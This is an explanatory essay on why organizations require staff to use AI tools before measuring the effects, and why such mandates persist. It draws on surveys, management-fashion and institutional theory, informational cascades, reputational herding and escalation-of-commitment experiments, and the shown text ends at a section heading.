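# Why organizations require staff to use AI before measuring its effects, and why the requirements last

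## What an AI adoption mandate is and what would count as evidence for it

An AI adoption mandate is a requirement from senior management that staff use AI tools in their work. Many companies have issued such mandates since 2025, mostly for chat assistants and coding tools, and some are much stricter than others. On March 31, 2025, a large medical-device company in China ordered about 5,000 employees to send its AI assistant at least 200 queries a month, with fines for repeated failure (Gong, Hou and colleagues, *When Less Is More*, 2026). A week later, Shopify's chief executive, Tobi Lütke, wrote in a memo that he expected everyone at the e-commerce company to learn to apply AI to their jobs (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *No AI, no job*).

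Measurement of AI tools has lagged well behind their adoption. LeadDev's *Most companies still aren't measuring AI coding tools* (2025) reports that 82% of organizations were not measuring the impact of those tools. A year later, the share that did had risen from 18% to 31%, according to LeadDev's *You bought the AI tool. Are your engineers using it?* (2026). LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, surveyed organizations in general, not only those with mandates, but many firms that require AI use also do so before measuring its effects. This is puzzling, because it would seem unwise to require a tool whose benefit is unclear, and unnecessary to set a quota if the tool plainly helped. It is also unclear why the requirement so often stays in force afterwards.

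### From a stated expectation to dismissal

The mildest mandate is a stated expectation, where management tells staff that using AI is part of the job but sets no number. A usage target adds a number, such as monthly queries or use of the tool at least once a week. An outcome target is a result that AI is supposed to produce. Micha Kaufman, chief executive of the freelance marketplace Fiverr, came close to setting one when, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, he told about 250 employees that he expected them to double or triple their output.

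Stricter mandates tie pay or promotion to AI use. A leaked memo at the consulting firm Accenture linked AI use to promotion, according to IT Brew's *Most companies are requiring employees to use AI*. Korn Ferry's *Use AI on the Job—Or Else* describes an employee who found a new category in her performance review, "technology utilization", listed below quality of work. The strictest companies dismiss people who refuse to use AI.

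The scale combines what a company asks for (expectations, usage targets and outcome targets) with what happens to staff who refuse (effects on pay, promotion and dismissal), so a single mandate can pair a modest demand with a severe penalty. The technology publication The Information reported that Meta's review system would evaluate developers on their AI usage, but a Meta spokesperson told IT Brew that reviews rest on the "impact generated by these tools" instead. Only under the reported version would a developer benefit from using the tool more regardless of the results.

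### How common mandates are

Estimates of how common AI mandates are range from 6% to 58%, depending on whether the pollster asks workers or business leaders. For *AI in the Workplace Statistics for 2026* (2026), the business site Founder Reports surveyed 2,078 employed US adults in April 2026 through Prolific, an online service that recruits paid volunteers for questionnaires. Six percent said their employer required AI use, and 2% said their employer banned it. Of the 1,295 US business leaders polled for *Survey Finds 6 in 10 Companies Now Require Employees To Use AI* (AIResumeBuilder.com, 2025), 24% said their company required AI in all roles and another 34% said it did so only for certain employees. One in ten of the companies with a requirement, or about 6% of all the companies polled, said they fired people who refused.

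The gap exists partly because a firm that requires AI of one department counts fully toward the 58% while most of its staff face no requirement. That can't explain all of it, because if the firms with a blanket rule were of ordinary size, roughly a quarter of workers would be under one, about four times the share who say they are. Some leaders probably count as a requirement what their staff take as advice, and 44% of the workers in the Founder Reports survey said that their employer had no clear AI policy or that they were unsure whether one existed. The Prolific sample also leans toward AI users. In it, 89% had used AI for work, against 52% in the Gallup survey that Kemp summarizes in *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* (2026), although the two polls define use differently. This lean would, if anything, make the sample overstate how many workers face a mandate.

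Rewards for AI skills look more widespread than outright requirements to use AI. HiBob, a vendor of personnel software, polled 1,200 managers in North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand in February and March 2026. In its *AI skills 2026 report* (2026), 67% said their organization linked AI skills to promotion and 50% to performance ratings. *AI skills now linked to promotion and performance at work* (Tilo, 2026) adds that 28% reported an explicit link to pay. Every respondent had taken part in decisions about AI during the previous year, so the sample leans toward firms already engaged with it. The 67% is also not a rate of mandates, because HiBob asked about skills, which a manager can judge without tracking how often anyone uses AI. Pressure without a rule is common too. SHRM, the US association for personnel managers, surveyed more than 5,000 workers for its June 2026 report *Navigating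 AI in the workplace*, and 45% of those early in their careers felt pressured to use AI.

### From access to business result

If an AI mandate benefits a company, it does so through a series of steps: staff get access to a tool, they use it, their own output changes, then their team's output, and finally the business result. The mandate acts near the start of this series, but the company benefits only at the end, and any step can succeed while the next one fails.

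Measures of access to AI differ from measures of its use. Kemp reports Gallup figures for the second quarter of 2026 in which 47% of US employees said their organization had integrated AI tools, while 52% used AI in their role, so some evidently use it without knowing of any rollout. Only 15% used it daily. Use does not necessarily change output, either. In a Gartner (2026) survey from early in the year, 19% of employees reported that AI saved them no time.

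Time that one person saves with AI can become work for others. Founder Reports gives an example in which someone saves 30 minutes, two colleagues each spend 20 minutes checking the result, and the team loses 10 minutes overall. In software development, much of the delay comes from steps other than writing code. Rebecca Murphey of Swarmia, a company that analyzes engineering work, told LeadDev that the bottlenecks are in waiting for tests, builds and releases. Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity* also finds the benefits mainly in individual tasks rather than in wider workplace systems.

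The effect of AI use on business results is the hardest to see. DX, which sells measurement tools to engineering managers, reports in its *AI-assisted engineering Q1 impact report* that daily AI users merge more pull requests (proposed code changes that other engineers review) than less frequent users, but that the extra speed may still not improve business results. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Of their firms, 69% used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. AI tools were much weaker for part of that period, so the survey is a poor guide to what AI can do now, but it does show that many firms can adopt AI well before most executives notice any effect.

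Common metrics measure different links in the chain. Token counts measure one near the beginning, where tokens are the units of text that AI providers use to track and bill usage.

| Metric | Link it measures | How it can rise without any benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Licenses issued | Access | The company buys more seats |
| Weekly active users | Use | People open the tool once a week |
| Tokens or queries | Use | People send long or pointless requests |
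| Lines of AI-written code | Between use and individual output | The tool writes more code for the same function |
| Merged pull requests per engineer | Individual output | Engineers split one change into several |
| Time to release, share of changes that fail | Team output | The team picks easier changes |
| Sales | Business result | Demand grows for unrelated reasons |

Figures lower in the table are harder for an employee to inflate, but more outside causes affect them. A company can be nearly certain that its mandate raised the token count without knowing whether it raised sales.

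### What would show that a mandate works

Suppose a company orders its engineers to use an AI assistant, and their output rises by 10% over the next six months. The order may have caused the rise, or the cause may be a better version of the assistant, an easier project or a round of experienced hires. To distinguish these causes, the company needs a baseline of output from before the order, a comparison group of similar staff who were not under the order during the same months, and an outcome measure that staff cannot easily inflate.

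A randomized trial chooses the comparison group at random. For example, a company could require 200 of its 400 engineers, chosen at random, to use an AI assistant and let the other 200 use it if they like. If the engineers under the requirement then fix an average of 11 faults a month and the others fix 10, the requirement led to about one extra fix per engineer per month, give or take chance differences between the groups.

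Companies seldom assign a mandate to branches at random, but they often introduce it in one branch before another. Researchers can then make a difference-in-differences estimate, which compares the change in the branch with the mandate to the change in the other branch over the same period. If monthly sales rise from 100 to 112 in the branch with the mandate and from 90 to 99 in the branch without it, the changes are 12 and 9, so the estimated effect is 3. Looking only at the branch with the mandate would give an estimate of 12, and comparing the two branches only afterwards would give 13. The method assumes that sales in both branches would have grown by the same amount without the mandate. Nobody can check this directly, so researchers usually look at whether sales in the two branches moved together in the months beforehand. When a mandate reaches everyone on the same day, as the 200-query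 order did, there is no branch without it to compare against, so Gong and colleagues describe what followed that order but don't present it as a measured effect.

Published figures often lack one of these parts. LeadDev repeats a figure from the AI company Anthropic, whose engineers merged 67% more pull requests per person per day after the company adopted its own coding tool, Claude Code. That figure has a baseline but no comparison group, so it also includes the effects of anything else that changed at Anthropic in those months. Another figure, which looks bad for mandates, has a comparison group but no baseline. In the Founder Reports survey, 73% of workers at companies that require AI had fixed or redone a colleague's AI-based work, compared with 30% at companies with no AI policy. The 73% is also based on only about 125 people, the 6% of respondents under a requirement. Workers who use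 AI daily are about twice as likely to report such repairs as those who rarely use it (59% against 28%), so the 73% may mostly reflect how much AI those workplaces use rather than the requirement itself.

Evidence for a mandate should include an outcome that staff cannot inflate, because a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. This is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. Suppose one employee sends 100 AI queries a month and finishes 10 reports, while another sends 50 and finishes 5. The query count is then a fair guide to work done. If the company starts requiring 200 queries, both might send 200 and still finish 10 and 5 reports, so the count no longer distinguishes them.

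*Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing* (Conaway, 2026) applies the law to companies that rank employees by tokens consumed. Tokenmaxxing means using AI to raise one's measured usage, whether or not it helps the work. Conaway, who writes for the software research program DORA, cites reports of developers who ran autonomous AI agents on nonsense projects to stay above the company average. Engineering managers seem to doubt such metrics too, since 58% of respondents in LeadDev's *The AI Impact Report 2026* (2026) called token metrics ineffective. Outcome targets can also be gamed, since an engineer who must merge twice as many pull requests can make each one half the size.

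### The tool's effect and the mandate's effect

Whether a tool helps is a separate question from whether requiring people to use it helps. A trial that gives an AI assistant to some workers but not others estimates the effect of the tool. To estimate the effect of a mandate, a trial must give everyone the tool and require only some of them to use it.

The two effects can differ a lot in size. Suppose 100 employees would produce equal output without AI, and 60 of them already use an assistant that makes each user 10% more productive. A mandate gets 30 more to use it with the same benefit, while the last 10 send empty queries just to be counted as users. Total output rises by just under 3%. If some of the original 60 also start sending empty queries to raise their usage figures, the gain is smaller.

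That sum also depends on the newcomers benefiting as much as the volunteers did, and people reasonably disagree about whether they would. Staff who avoid a tool may have tried it and found that it suits their work badly, in which case requiring them to use it would gain little. Or habit and the effort of learning may have kept them from something useful, in which case a push could help them more than it would help anyone else. Paul Fogel, who leads Korn Ferry's software practice, sees a "natural reluctance" among software developers and technical writers, who have spent their careers mastering a craft. That reluctance fits both explanations, because experts may be slow to change or may be the people best placed to see a tool's faults.

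Evidence for a mandate must also show that it works better than the alternatives. The job site Indeed raised AI adoption from 25% to 97% with a self-paced course, support from engineering leaders and places to swap experience, according to DX's *State of AI impact in engineering Q2 report* (2026). Indeed suggested a target for the training but did not require staff to use the tools. This case has no comparison group either, and improvements in the tools may have drawn in some users, but it shows that near-universal use is possible without a requirement. In *Mind the Gap*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) find that adoption across Europe and the United States is closely linked to whether firms actively encourage it. Encouragement is much weaker than a quota, however, and the firms that encourage AI most may also be those where it is most useful.

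### What "without evidence" can mean

A company that requires staff to use AI "without evidence" may have no evidence at all, evidence from elsewhere, or evidence only on usage. Having none is fairly common. LeadDev found that 31% of organizations measure the impact of their AI developer tools, while 48% are still working out how to. A company with no evidence acts on a forecast. Most executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues had seen no effect from AI, but on average the executives predicted that it would raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% over the next three years.

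Evidence from outside the organization usually comes from a trial at another company, with different tasks and often an older tool. It normally shows the effects of the tool, not of requiring staff to use it. It can still be a sound reason to begin, particularly if the mandate is easy to reverse and waiting would do a lot of harm. Conaway grants that teams cannot gain anything from AI until they use it.

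Usage data is the easiest kind of evidence to mistake for proof that AI has improved results. Swagatam Basu, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, says that most leaders are "mistaking basic access or adoption metrics for transformation". If staff send more queries after being ordered to, the increase shows only that they complied. Bryan Ackermann, who heads AI strategy at Korn Ferry, attributes the spread of usage ratings to "a massive push to prove that AI investments made sense", but whether they made sense depends on the results of using AI, which usage ratings don't measure.

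## Theories of why managers adopt practices before testing them

Economists and sociologists were asking why managers adopt untested practices long before companies could require staff to use AI. Their explanations differ mainly in the motive they attribute to the manager. A manager may want to look modern, keep the confidence of investors and customers, learn from what other companies have done, or protect a personal reputation. A manager may also have calculated that waiting for evidence would do more harm than good. One person can have several of these motives at once, but they lead to different predictions about which companies will require staff to use AI, what those companies will measure and when they will drop the requirement.

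### Management fashion

*Management Fashion* (Abrahamson, 1996) defines a management fashion as a fairly short-lived collective belief that a technique is at the forefront of management progress. Its example is the quality circle, a regular meeting in which workers discuss how to improve their product. Most of the largest American companies adopted quality circles in the early 1980s and dropped them within a few years.

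Shareholders, employees and the public create demand for management fashions by expecting managers to be rational, which means using the most efficient methods to reach important goals. Often nobody knows which methods are most efficient, but a manager who cannot show that a practice works can still show that well-informed people believe in it. These groups also expect methods to keep improving, so no single practice satisfies them for long.

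Consulting firms, management gurus, the business press and business schools supply managers with new techniques. Abrahamson calls them fashion setters. They try to sense what managers are beginning to want, pick techniques that might satisfy it, and publish arguments for them. They also compete to be early, since a consultancy that promotes a technique after everyone else looks behind the times. A careful trial can take months or years, so a fashion setter who waits for one will usually publish after its competitors.

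Much of this fits AI mandates. Accenture advises other companies on AI and, according to the leaked memo, links its own staff's promotion to using it. Several of the surveys on how employers reward or track AI use come from firms that sell personnel software or measurement tools. A manager who reads in one of them that two-thirds of organizations link AI skills to promotion learns that the practice is common, but not whether it works. Abrahamson's fashion setters also include "hero managers", executives whom others imitate, and Shopify's Tobi Lütke is a plausible example. Abrahamson and Piazza (2020) note in *A Review of the Fads and Fashion Literature for the Digital Age* that social media has changed how managers look for new practices and how those practices spread. One executive's memo can now reach other executives within hours without going through a consultant or journalist.

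A company that sells AI tools can gain from requiring its own staff to use them even if they work no faster. The requirement serves as advertising, because customers may reasonably doubt a tool that its maker's own engineers avoid. It also means that a large group of employees find faults in the product before customers do. An insurer or a retailer that copies the requirement gets neither benefit.

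If fashion drives AI mandates, their timing should follow what the press and consultants publish more closely than the company's own results, and they should lapse when a newer idea arrives. The theory would be weakened if companies concentrated mandates in the departments where trials had found the largest gains, or kept them for years after the publicity faded. A lapsed mandate would be ambiguous evidence, because companies might also drop mandates once everyone uses the tools anyway, just as few offices need a rule requiring staff to use email.

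A fashionable practice can still be a good one. *Managerial Fads and Fashions* (Abrahamson, 1991) argues that the processes that spread efficient innovations may coexist with those that spread inefficient ones. Abrahamson's 1996 article adds that managers take up fashions partly to learn about techniques that might solve real problems. Some readers praised that article for exposing unethical consultants, while others resented the idea that social pressure affects managers at all. Abrahamson replied in *Management fashion, academic fashion, and enduring truths* (1996) that both groups had missed his main point, that fashions deserve serious study because they are more than a product of psychology and social pressure.

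### Legitimacy and ceremonial adoption

Investors, customers and recruits usually cannot see how well a company does its work. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organizations therefore survive partly by having the structures that outsiders regard as proper, whether or not those structures make the work more efficient. They called the beliefs behind such structures myths, though a myth in this sense can be true. Boxenbaum explains in *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* that a solution to a problem many organizations see becomes a myth when people widely believe it is the proper one. Meyer and Rowan included technologies among their examples. Using an accepted technology makes an organization look modern and "displays responsibility and avoids claims of negligence". An AI mandate likewise makes it hard to accuse the executive who issued it of ignoring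 AI.

Practices that outsiders approve of often fit the work badly. According to Meyer and Rowan, organizations cope by decoupling, which means they keep the official structure in place, let staff work as the job requires, and avoid checking whether the two match. They also replace goals they might visibly miss with goals they can hardly fail to meet. Hospitals, for example, aim to treat patients rather than cure them, and try to ignore information on cure rates. Schools likewise play down measures of student achievement. If AI mandates are similarly ceremonial, companies skip the evaluation deliberately because it could only embarrass them.

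A decoupled AI mandate would come with an announcement, a training course and a dashboard, while most of the work went on as before. The company would use its number of weekly active users the way the hospital uses its number of patients treated. The close inspection under the stricter mandates fits the theory badly, however, because Meyer and Rowan expected ceremonial organizations to inspect as little as possible and to assume that everyone was acting in good faith. The Chinese medical-device company with the 200-query quota inspected its staff closely, although it counted their use of AI rather than the results.

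Meyer and Rowan thought that staff who have publicly committed themselves to a ceremonial structure often find informal ways to make things work, and that the confidence this takes is "in no way fraudulent". A mandate to use AI that began as a display for investors could therefore still lead some employees to find good uses for it.

In *The iron cage revisited*, DiMaggio and Powell (2000, reprinted from 1983) asked why organizations in the same field become so alike. They observed that managers who each try to improve their own organization paradoxically make all of them more similar. They attributed this to coercive, mimetic and normative pressure. Coercive pressure comes from political influence and the need for legitimacy, and a parent company that asks every subsidiary for an AI adoption figure would exert it. Mimetic pressure is the tendency to copy others when unsure what to do. Normative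 pressure comes from the professions, as when heads of engineering learn from the same courses and conferences what a competent head of engineering does.

Each of these pressures would produce a different pattern of AI mandates. If owners coerce companies, those with the same owner should issue similar mandates at about the same time. Imitation should be most common where nobody can tell how much the tool helps. If professional norms matter most, mandates should spread as people change jobs, for example when a new chief technology officer introduces the rule from their previous employer.

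Meyer and Rowan also indicated that their theory should hold least where outsiders can easily evaluate what an organization produces, because its success then tends to depend more on efficiency and less on ceremony. A call center can count the cases it resolves each hour, while a research department has no comparable figure. The institutional explanation would be much weaker if unevaluated AI mandates were as common in call centers as in research departments. It would also be weaker if companies regularly published unfavorable evaluations of their own mandates.

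Abrahamson's later work contrasts fashion theory, which explains management techniques that pass, with institutional theory, which explains those that last. Aksom attributes the difference to the expectation of progress, which keeps pushing organizations toward newer practices. Most AI mandates are less than two years old, so their survival so far fits either theory. The contrast may also not apply to them, because a company can require staff to use AI for years while replacing the tool every few months, and so appear to progress without dropping the mandate.

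### Informational cascades

Managers can all adopt a worthless practice even if none of them cares about appearances. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) models people who decide one after another whether to adopt something. Each person has some imperfect information about its value, called a private signal, and sees what earlier people decided but not what they knew. An informational cascade begins when the earlier decisions are strong enough evidence that the next person will follow them whatever their own signal is.

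Suppose that AI mandates are equally likely to be worthwhile or worthless, and that each company has a private signal that is right 70% of the time. When the evidence is balanced, a company follows its own signal. The first company adopts a mandate if its signal is good and rejects it if not, so the second can infer the first's signal from its decision. If the first adopted and the second also has a good signal, the second adopts. If the second has a bad signal, the two signals cancel out, so it follows its own and rejects the mandate. Two adoptions in a row therefore mean that both companies had good signals.

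Two good signals have a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 if mandates are worthwhile and 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 if they are worthless, so the odds are 49 to 9 that mandates are worthwhile. If the third company's own signal is bad, it multiplies those odds by 3/7, which leaves them at 7 to 3. Mandates are still 70% likely to be worthwhile, so the company adopts them despite its own signal. The fourth company knows that the third would have adopted whatever its signal, so it learns nothing from that adoption and faces the same odds of 49 to 9. The same is true of every company after it.

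If mandates are worthless, the first two companies both adopt with probability 0.09 and both reject with probability 0.49. Otherwise they split, their decisions cancel, and the third company decides as if it were the first. This repeats until a pair agrees and starts a cascade. The probability that the cascade is one of adoption is therefore 0.09/(0.09 + 0.49), or about 16%. A cascade has almost certainly begun by the time ten companies have decided, since the chance of five split pairs in a row is only about 1%.

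In Bikhchandani and colleagues' model, an undecided company tosses a coin, which raises the chance of a wrong cascade from 16% to about 25%. The chance rises because the second company sometimes follows the first against its own signal, and every later company may then be relying on a single good signal without knowing it.

Imitation is sensible for each company because it lowers the chance of error to 16%, from 30% if the company relied on its own signal. But the companies would do better by sharing their signals. If 21 of them did so and followed the majority, they would be wrong less than 3% of the time. In a cascade, the chance of error stays near 16% however many companies join, and when they are wrong, nearly all of them are wrong at once.

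An industry can make worse decisions when the first company to decide is better informed than the rest. Suppose the first company's signal is right 75% of the time and everyone else's 70%. Each later company then does best to follow the first, whatever its own signal, so the industry depends on one signal that is wrong 25% of the time. This may be relevant to memos from admired technology companies, because other firms probably assume those companies know more about AI. An AI vendor is a poor leader for a different reason. If it would require its staff to use its own product whatever it privately thought of the results, its mandate is no evidence that the product helps, and companies that treat it as evidence start their cascade with one fewer real signal than they think.

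Because a cascade depends on so few signals, it breaks easily. In the example, one published trial with a bad result, as reliable as a single company's signal, would cancel one of the two good signals behind the adoptions, and the next company with a bad signal would reject. Bikhchandani and colleagues give a possible case from farming. Among 84 growers in a New Mexico village, the share planting a hybrid corn rose from nothing in 1945 to 60% in 1947, because the hybrid yielded three times as much as the old seed. Two years later the share had fallen to 3%, after the villagers decided the new corn tasted worse. A rise in merged code changes could mislead companies as the higher yield misled the growers, if the extra code turned out to be hard to maintain.

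A little public evidence also makes a correct cascade much more likely. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated the probability of a correct cascade by the thousandth decision maker when a practice is worthwhile and each signal is right 75% of the time. The probability is 0.81 with no public evidence, 0.86 with an average of one public signal per thousand decisions, and 0.98 with an average of ten. Companies that publish evaluations of their mandates therefore help many others, though they may have little reason of their own to publish.

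If cascades explain AI mandates, credible bad news should end many of them quickly, and mandates that survived a run of unfavorable trials would count against the explanation. This test assumes that managers reason correctly about what others knew. *Rational and Naive Herding*, by Eyster and Rabin, instead models people who treat every earlier adoption as independent evidence. After ten adoptions in a row, such a manager counts ten good signals and puts the odds in favor of the practice at nearly 4,800 to 1, when the correct odds are 49 to 9. One bad trial would hardly change that manager's mind. Headlines such as the one reporting that six in ten companies now require AI probably encourage this mistake, because they give the number of adopters but not how many of them had evidence.

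The basic model also allows only two choices, adopt or reject. AI mandates vary in strictness, however. A company with doubts could state a mild expectation where a confident one would set a quota, so the strictness of a mandate would reveal something about what its managers knew. In *On the Robustness of Herds*, Chari and Kehoe (2002) discuss the objection that herds disappear once people can choose how much to invest. They reply that it is not devastating, because the early models also made the artificial assumption that people move in a fixed order.

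A more serious limit for AI mandates is that each company in the model decides once and never sees the result. A real company can check its own output a few months later. Cascades can therefore explain why a careful manager starts a mandate without testing it, but they can explain its continuation only if nobody checks that output.

### Reputational herding

Managers may follow the crowd even when they have good private reasons for doubt. In *Herd Behavior and Investment*, Scharfstein and Stein (1990) showed that it can be rational for managers who worry about their standing in the job market to copy other managers' investments and ignore what they know themselves, even though this is bad for society. Barber, Heath and Odean, in *Reason-based Choice Among Group and Individual Investors in the Stock Market*, recall a well-known case from computing in which managers bought expensive IBM machines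 when cheaper ones were probably just as good, because "no one ever got fired for buying IBM".

In Scharfstein and Stein's model, some managers are able and others are not, but none of them know which kind they are. Able managers receive real information, while the others receive noise. The crucial assumption, according to *Reputational Herding* (Moreno de Barreda, 2011), is that able managers "observe a piece of the same truth". They therefore tend to agree, even when they are wrong. As a result, a manager who fails alongside others might still be able but unlucky, whereas one who fails alone looks incompetent.

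An example with numbers shows how large the difference can be. Suppose half of all managers are able, and that all able managers see the same signal about an AI mandate, which is right 80% of the time. The others see the result of a coin toss, and the mandate is equally likely to work or fail. One manager has already adopted it, and a second must decide. Onlookers later find out whether the mandate worked, and they assume that each manager acted on the signal he or she saw. They would then put the chance that the second manager is able at these levels, up or down from 50%:

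| Second manager's choice | The mandate works | The mandate fails |
|---|---|---|
| Adopts as well | 65% | 46% |
| Refuses | 13% | 53% |

Failing together lowers the second manager's rating by 4 points, while refusing alone and being wrong lowers it by 37. Refusing alone and being right raises it by only 3, because two able managers never disagree in this example, so disagreement shows that at least one of them is not able. If the second manager's signal is bad, it cancels the first manager's good one, and the mandate is equally likely to succeed or fail. Adopting then gives an average rating of about 56%, against 33% for refusing. Refusing would give the better average only if the manager were at least about 88% sure that the mandate would fail. Onlookers may realize that everyone adopts regardless and stop drawing conclusions from adoption, in which case the second manager's rating stays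 at 50%, still above the 33% for refusing.

Scharfstein and Stein thought that managers would herd only if able managers' signals were correlated. In *Herd Behavior and Investment*, a comment on their article, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) showed that this correlation is necessary only in the special case where a manager's signal reveals nothing about the manager's ability. Otherwise, managers can herd even if able ones form their views independently. If people already expect AI to pay off, and another company's adoption makes them more confident, a favorable opinion is the one most likely to prove right. An able manager would therefore most likely hold that opinion, so a manager with doubts has a reason to hide them.

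The stock market can have the same effect without any other company moving first. Brandenburger and a co-author show that managers who care about the current share price may do what investors expect even when their own, better information suggests otherwise. Investors' prior beliefs can prevail even when a great many informed firms face the same decision. If this explains AI mandates, companies whose executives depend heavily on the share price should issue more of them than similar companies without outside shareholders.

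Unlike cascades, concern for reputation also explains why measurements are missing. Hirshleifer, who helped develop the cascade model, reviewed how managers use investment to build reputations. He describes a bias toward making short-term indicators look good and a tendency to bring good news forward and delay bad news. Within weeks of a mandate, a company can report the share of staff using AI, and that share will almost certainly rise. A proper evaluation takes longer and might bring bad news, so a manager worried about appearances has reason to publish the usage figure and postpone the evaluation.

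Reputational herding explains followers better than leaders. In the model in *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding*, decision makers with high reputations are less likely to herd, because they trust their own information more and a bad outcome hurts them less. A celebrated founder who issued one of the first AI mandates was therefore probably not copying others to protect a reputation. It would be evidence against the theory if mandates were as common among owner-managers, who answer to nobody, as among hired executives, or if boards treated a failed mandate just as harshly when every competitor had made the same mistake.

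Managers' private opinions could help distinguish reputational herding from cascades. In a cascade, managers sincerely believe the mandate will probably benefit their company, because they have reasonably given other companies' decisions more weight than their own doubts. Under reputational herding, some would admit in an anonymous survey that they expect little benefit. Executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues forecast modest productivity gains, which looks like mild but sincere optimism. However, the survey covered executives in general, and those who issue strict mandates may think differently.

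### Reasons to act before the evidence is in

Companies can learn some of what they need to know about a tool only by using it. Staff have to find out which tasks suit an AI assistant and how to check its work, and the answers differ between companies. Abrahamson likewise described adopting fashions as partly a way of learning. Each company has a reason to wait, since it can learn from others' experience without experimenting itself, but if every company waits, nobody produces the evidence.

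When few employees use a tool voluntarily, their employer can be slow to learn whether it helps. If a company offers an assistant to 100 engineers and 15 use it regularly, a year of records may not be enough to distinguish a 10% improvement from chance. Those 15 are also probably the engineers the tool suits best. Requiring everyone to use it would produce more data sooner, and from a wider range of people, though some of the data would be worthless because employees would send queries only to satisfy the rule.

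Early results can also look worse than they are. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this pattern the productivity J-curve. A major new technology pays off only after companies have invested in new procedures, skills and ways of organizing work. Ordinary statistics include the labor that goes into these investments but leave out most of what it creates, so measured productivity falls at first. Later the investments raise output, and measured productivity is too high because the statistics don't include them as an input.

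Suppose a company has 100 engineers who each complete one unit of work a month. For six months, ten of them rebuild the company's tests so that others can safely use AI-written code, and recorded output drops from 100 units a month to 90. Once the ten return to their usual work, output is 105. An evaluation in the third month would show a 10% loss, while one in the ninth month would show a 5% gain but leave out the 60 units the company gave up during the rebuild, which take a year of higher output to recover.

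The J-curve is a good reason to be patient, but companies can use it as an excuse, because a useless tool also reduces output at first. A company that relies on it should be able to name the investments it is making and the date by which it expects output to recover. If it has only bought licenses and set a quota, it has little reason to expect improvement.

The speed at which AI tools improve can also favor starting early. If a company tests January's version until July, a disappointing result may be out of date by the time managers read it. But fast improvement is also a reason to wait, since the company would get a better tool and avoid training staff on a version that will soon disappear. Fast improvement clearly supports repeating the evaluation, because no single result, good or bad, will stay valid for long.

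### What an early rollout is worth

A simple calculation shows when starting early is more profitable than running a pilot first. Suppose a company is considering an AI tool over 36 months. The tool has a 60% chance of gaining the company $100,000 a month and a 40% chance of losing it $80,000 a month. The company can find out which is true in six months, either by rolling the tool out and measuring the results or by first running a small pilot, which costs $50,000 and brings no gains while it lasts.

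| Policy | If the tool helps (0.6) | If it harms (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll out at once, measure, stop after 6 months if it harms | 36 × 100 = 3,600 | 6 × −80 = −480 | 1,968 |
| Pilot for 6 months, then roll out only if it helps | 30 × 100 − 50 = 2,950 | −50 | 1,750 |
| Roll out at once and never evaluate | 36 × 100 = 3,600 | 36 × −80 = −2,880 | 1,008 |

The best policy is to adopt the tool immediately and measure its effects, so adopting early is not a mistake in itself. An immediate rollout without an evaluation starts on the same day with the same lack of evidence, but it is worth 960 less. The company should therefore be willing to pay at most 960 to find out whether the tool works. Even the rollout without an evaluation is worth more than never adopting the tool, which helps explain why a careless mandate can seem justified to the people who issued it.

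The advantage over a pilot is smaller, at 218, and depends on the assumptions. A pilot would be better if the tool had less than about a 40% chance of helping, or if a harmful tool lost more than about 171 a month. Losses could easily be that large where a mistake could leak customers' data or injure someone. A pilot would also be better if stopping a failed rollout cost more than 545, for example because the company had signed a long contract or dismissed people whose work it still needed.

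A company that gives everyone the tool at once has no comparison group, so it may need more than six months to learn whether the tool helps. If it needed 13 months, the pilot would be worth more than the full rollout. The company could also start with half its staff and extend the tool to the rest after six months if it helped. This option is worth 1,884, assuming that gains and losses are proportional to the number of users, and it provides a comparison group. It is worth more than the full rollout if a company that chose the full rollout would need nine months or more to learn whether the tool helps.

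Because of the J-curve, an early evaluation could reject a good tool during its dip. In this example, the company loses 3,000 in later gains for each good tool it wrongly drops after six months. Even so, the measured rollout remains better than the unevaluated one unless the evaluation rejects more than about 53% of good tools. Waiting longer before judging would make such errors rarer.

The most important assumption for AI mandates is that managers will stop a rollout when the results are bad. The less often they stop a harmful rollout, the further the measured rollout's expected value falls from 1,968 toward 1,008, and it drops below the pilot's 1,750 if they stop less than about 77% of the time. The comparison assumes that managers would heed a bad pilot, which is probably easier because ending a small pilot embarrasses fewer people than withdrawing an order the chief executive has given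 to the whole company.

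## Experiments on why decision makers persist

Rolling out an untested AI tool early can be a good bet, but only if managers stop when the results are bad. Psychologists have studied whether people do stop since the 1970s. They use the term "escalation of commitment" for continuing or increasing investment in a course of action after signs that it is failing. Later researchers have often failed to reproduce the result of the experiment that made the idea famous, and persisting is sometimes the right choice.

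### Staw's investment experiment

In *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, Staw (1976) asked business students to act as the finance chief of a fictional company with two divisions, consumer products and industrial products. Each division's annual earnings had fallen over a decade from about $15 million to a small loss. One division would receive an extra $10 million for research and development. The students then saw the next five years' results and divided another $20 million between the divisions however they liked.

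Staw had some students choose the first division themselves and told others that a different executive had chosen it. He then told some that the chosen division had returned to profit while the other declined further, and told the rest the opposite. *Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993) later reused his figures, in which the declining division's annual loss grew from about $1.1 million to $4.2 million. The table shows how much of the $20 million went to the division that had received the first investment.

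| Who chose the division | After bad results | After good results |
|---|---|---|
| The student | $13.0 million | $9.2 million |
| Another executive | $9.4 million | $8.4 million |

Students who had chosen the failing division themselves gave it the most money, about $3.6 million more than students who had inherited the decision and seen the same bad results. Staw attributed this to self-justification. Cutting the division's funds would mean admitting that the first $10 million was a mistake, while investing more would leave a chance that the choice would turn out well. Students who had inherited the decision had no mistake of their own to admit.

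The students may also have thought that a struggling division needed the money more. Students whose chosen division had done well gave it only 46% of the $20 million and gave the other 54%, or $10.8 million, to the declining division they had rejected. Having chosen the declining division therefore raised its share by about $2.2 million, less than the $3.8 million gap in the top row.

### Money already spent

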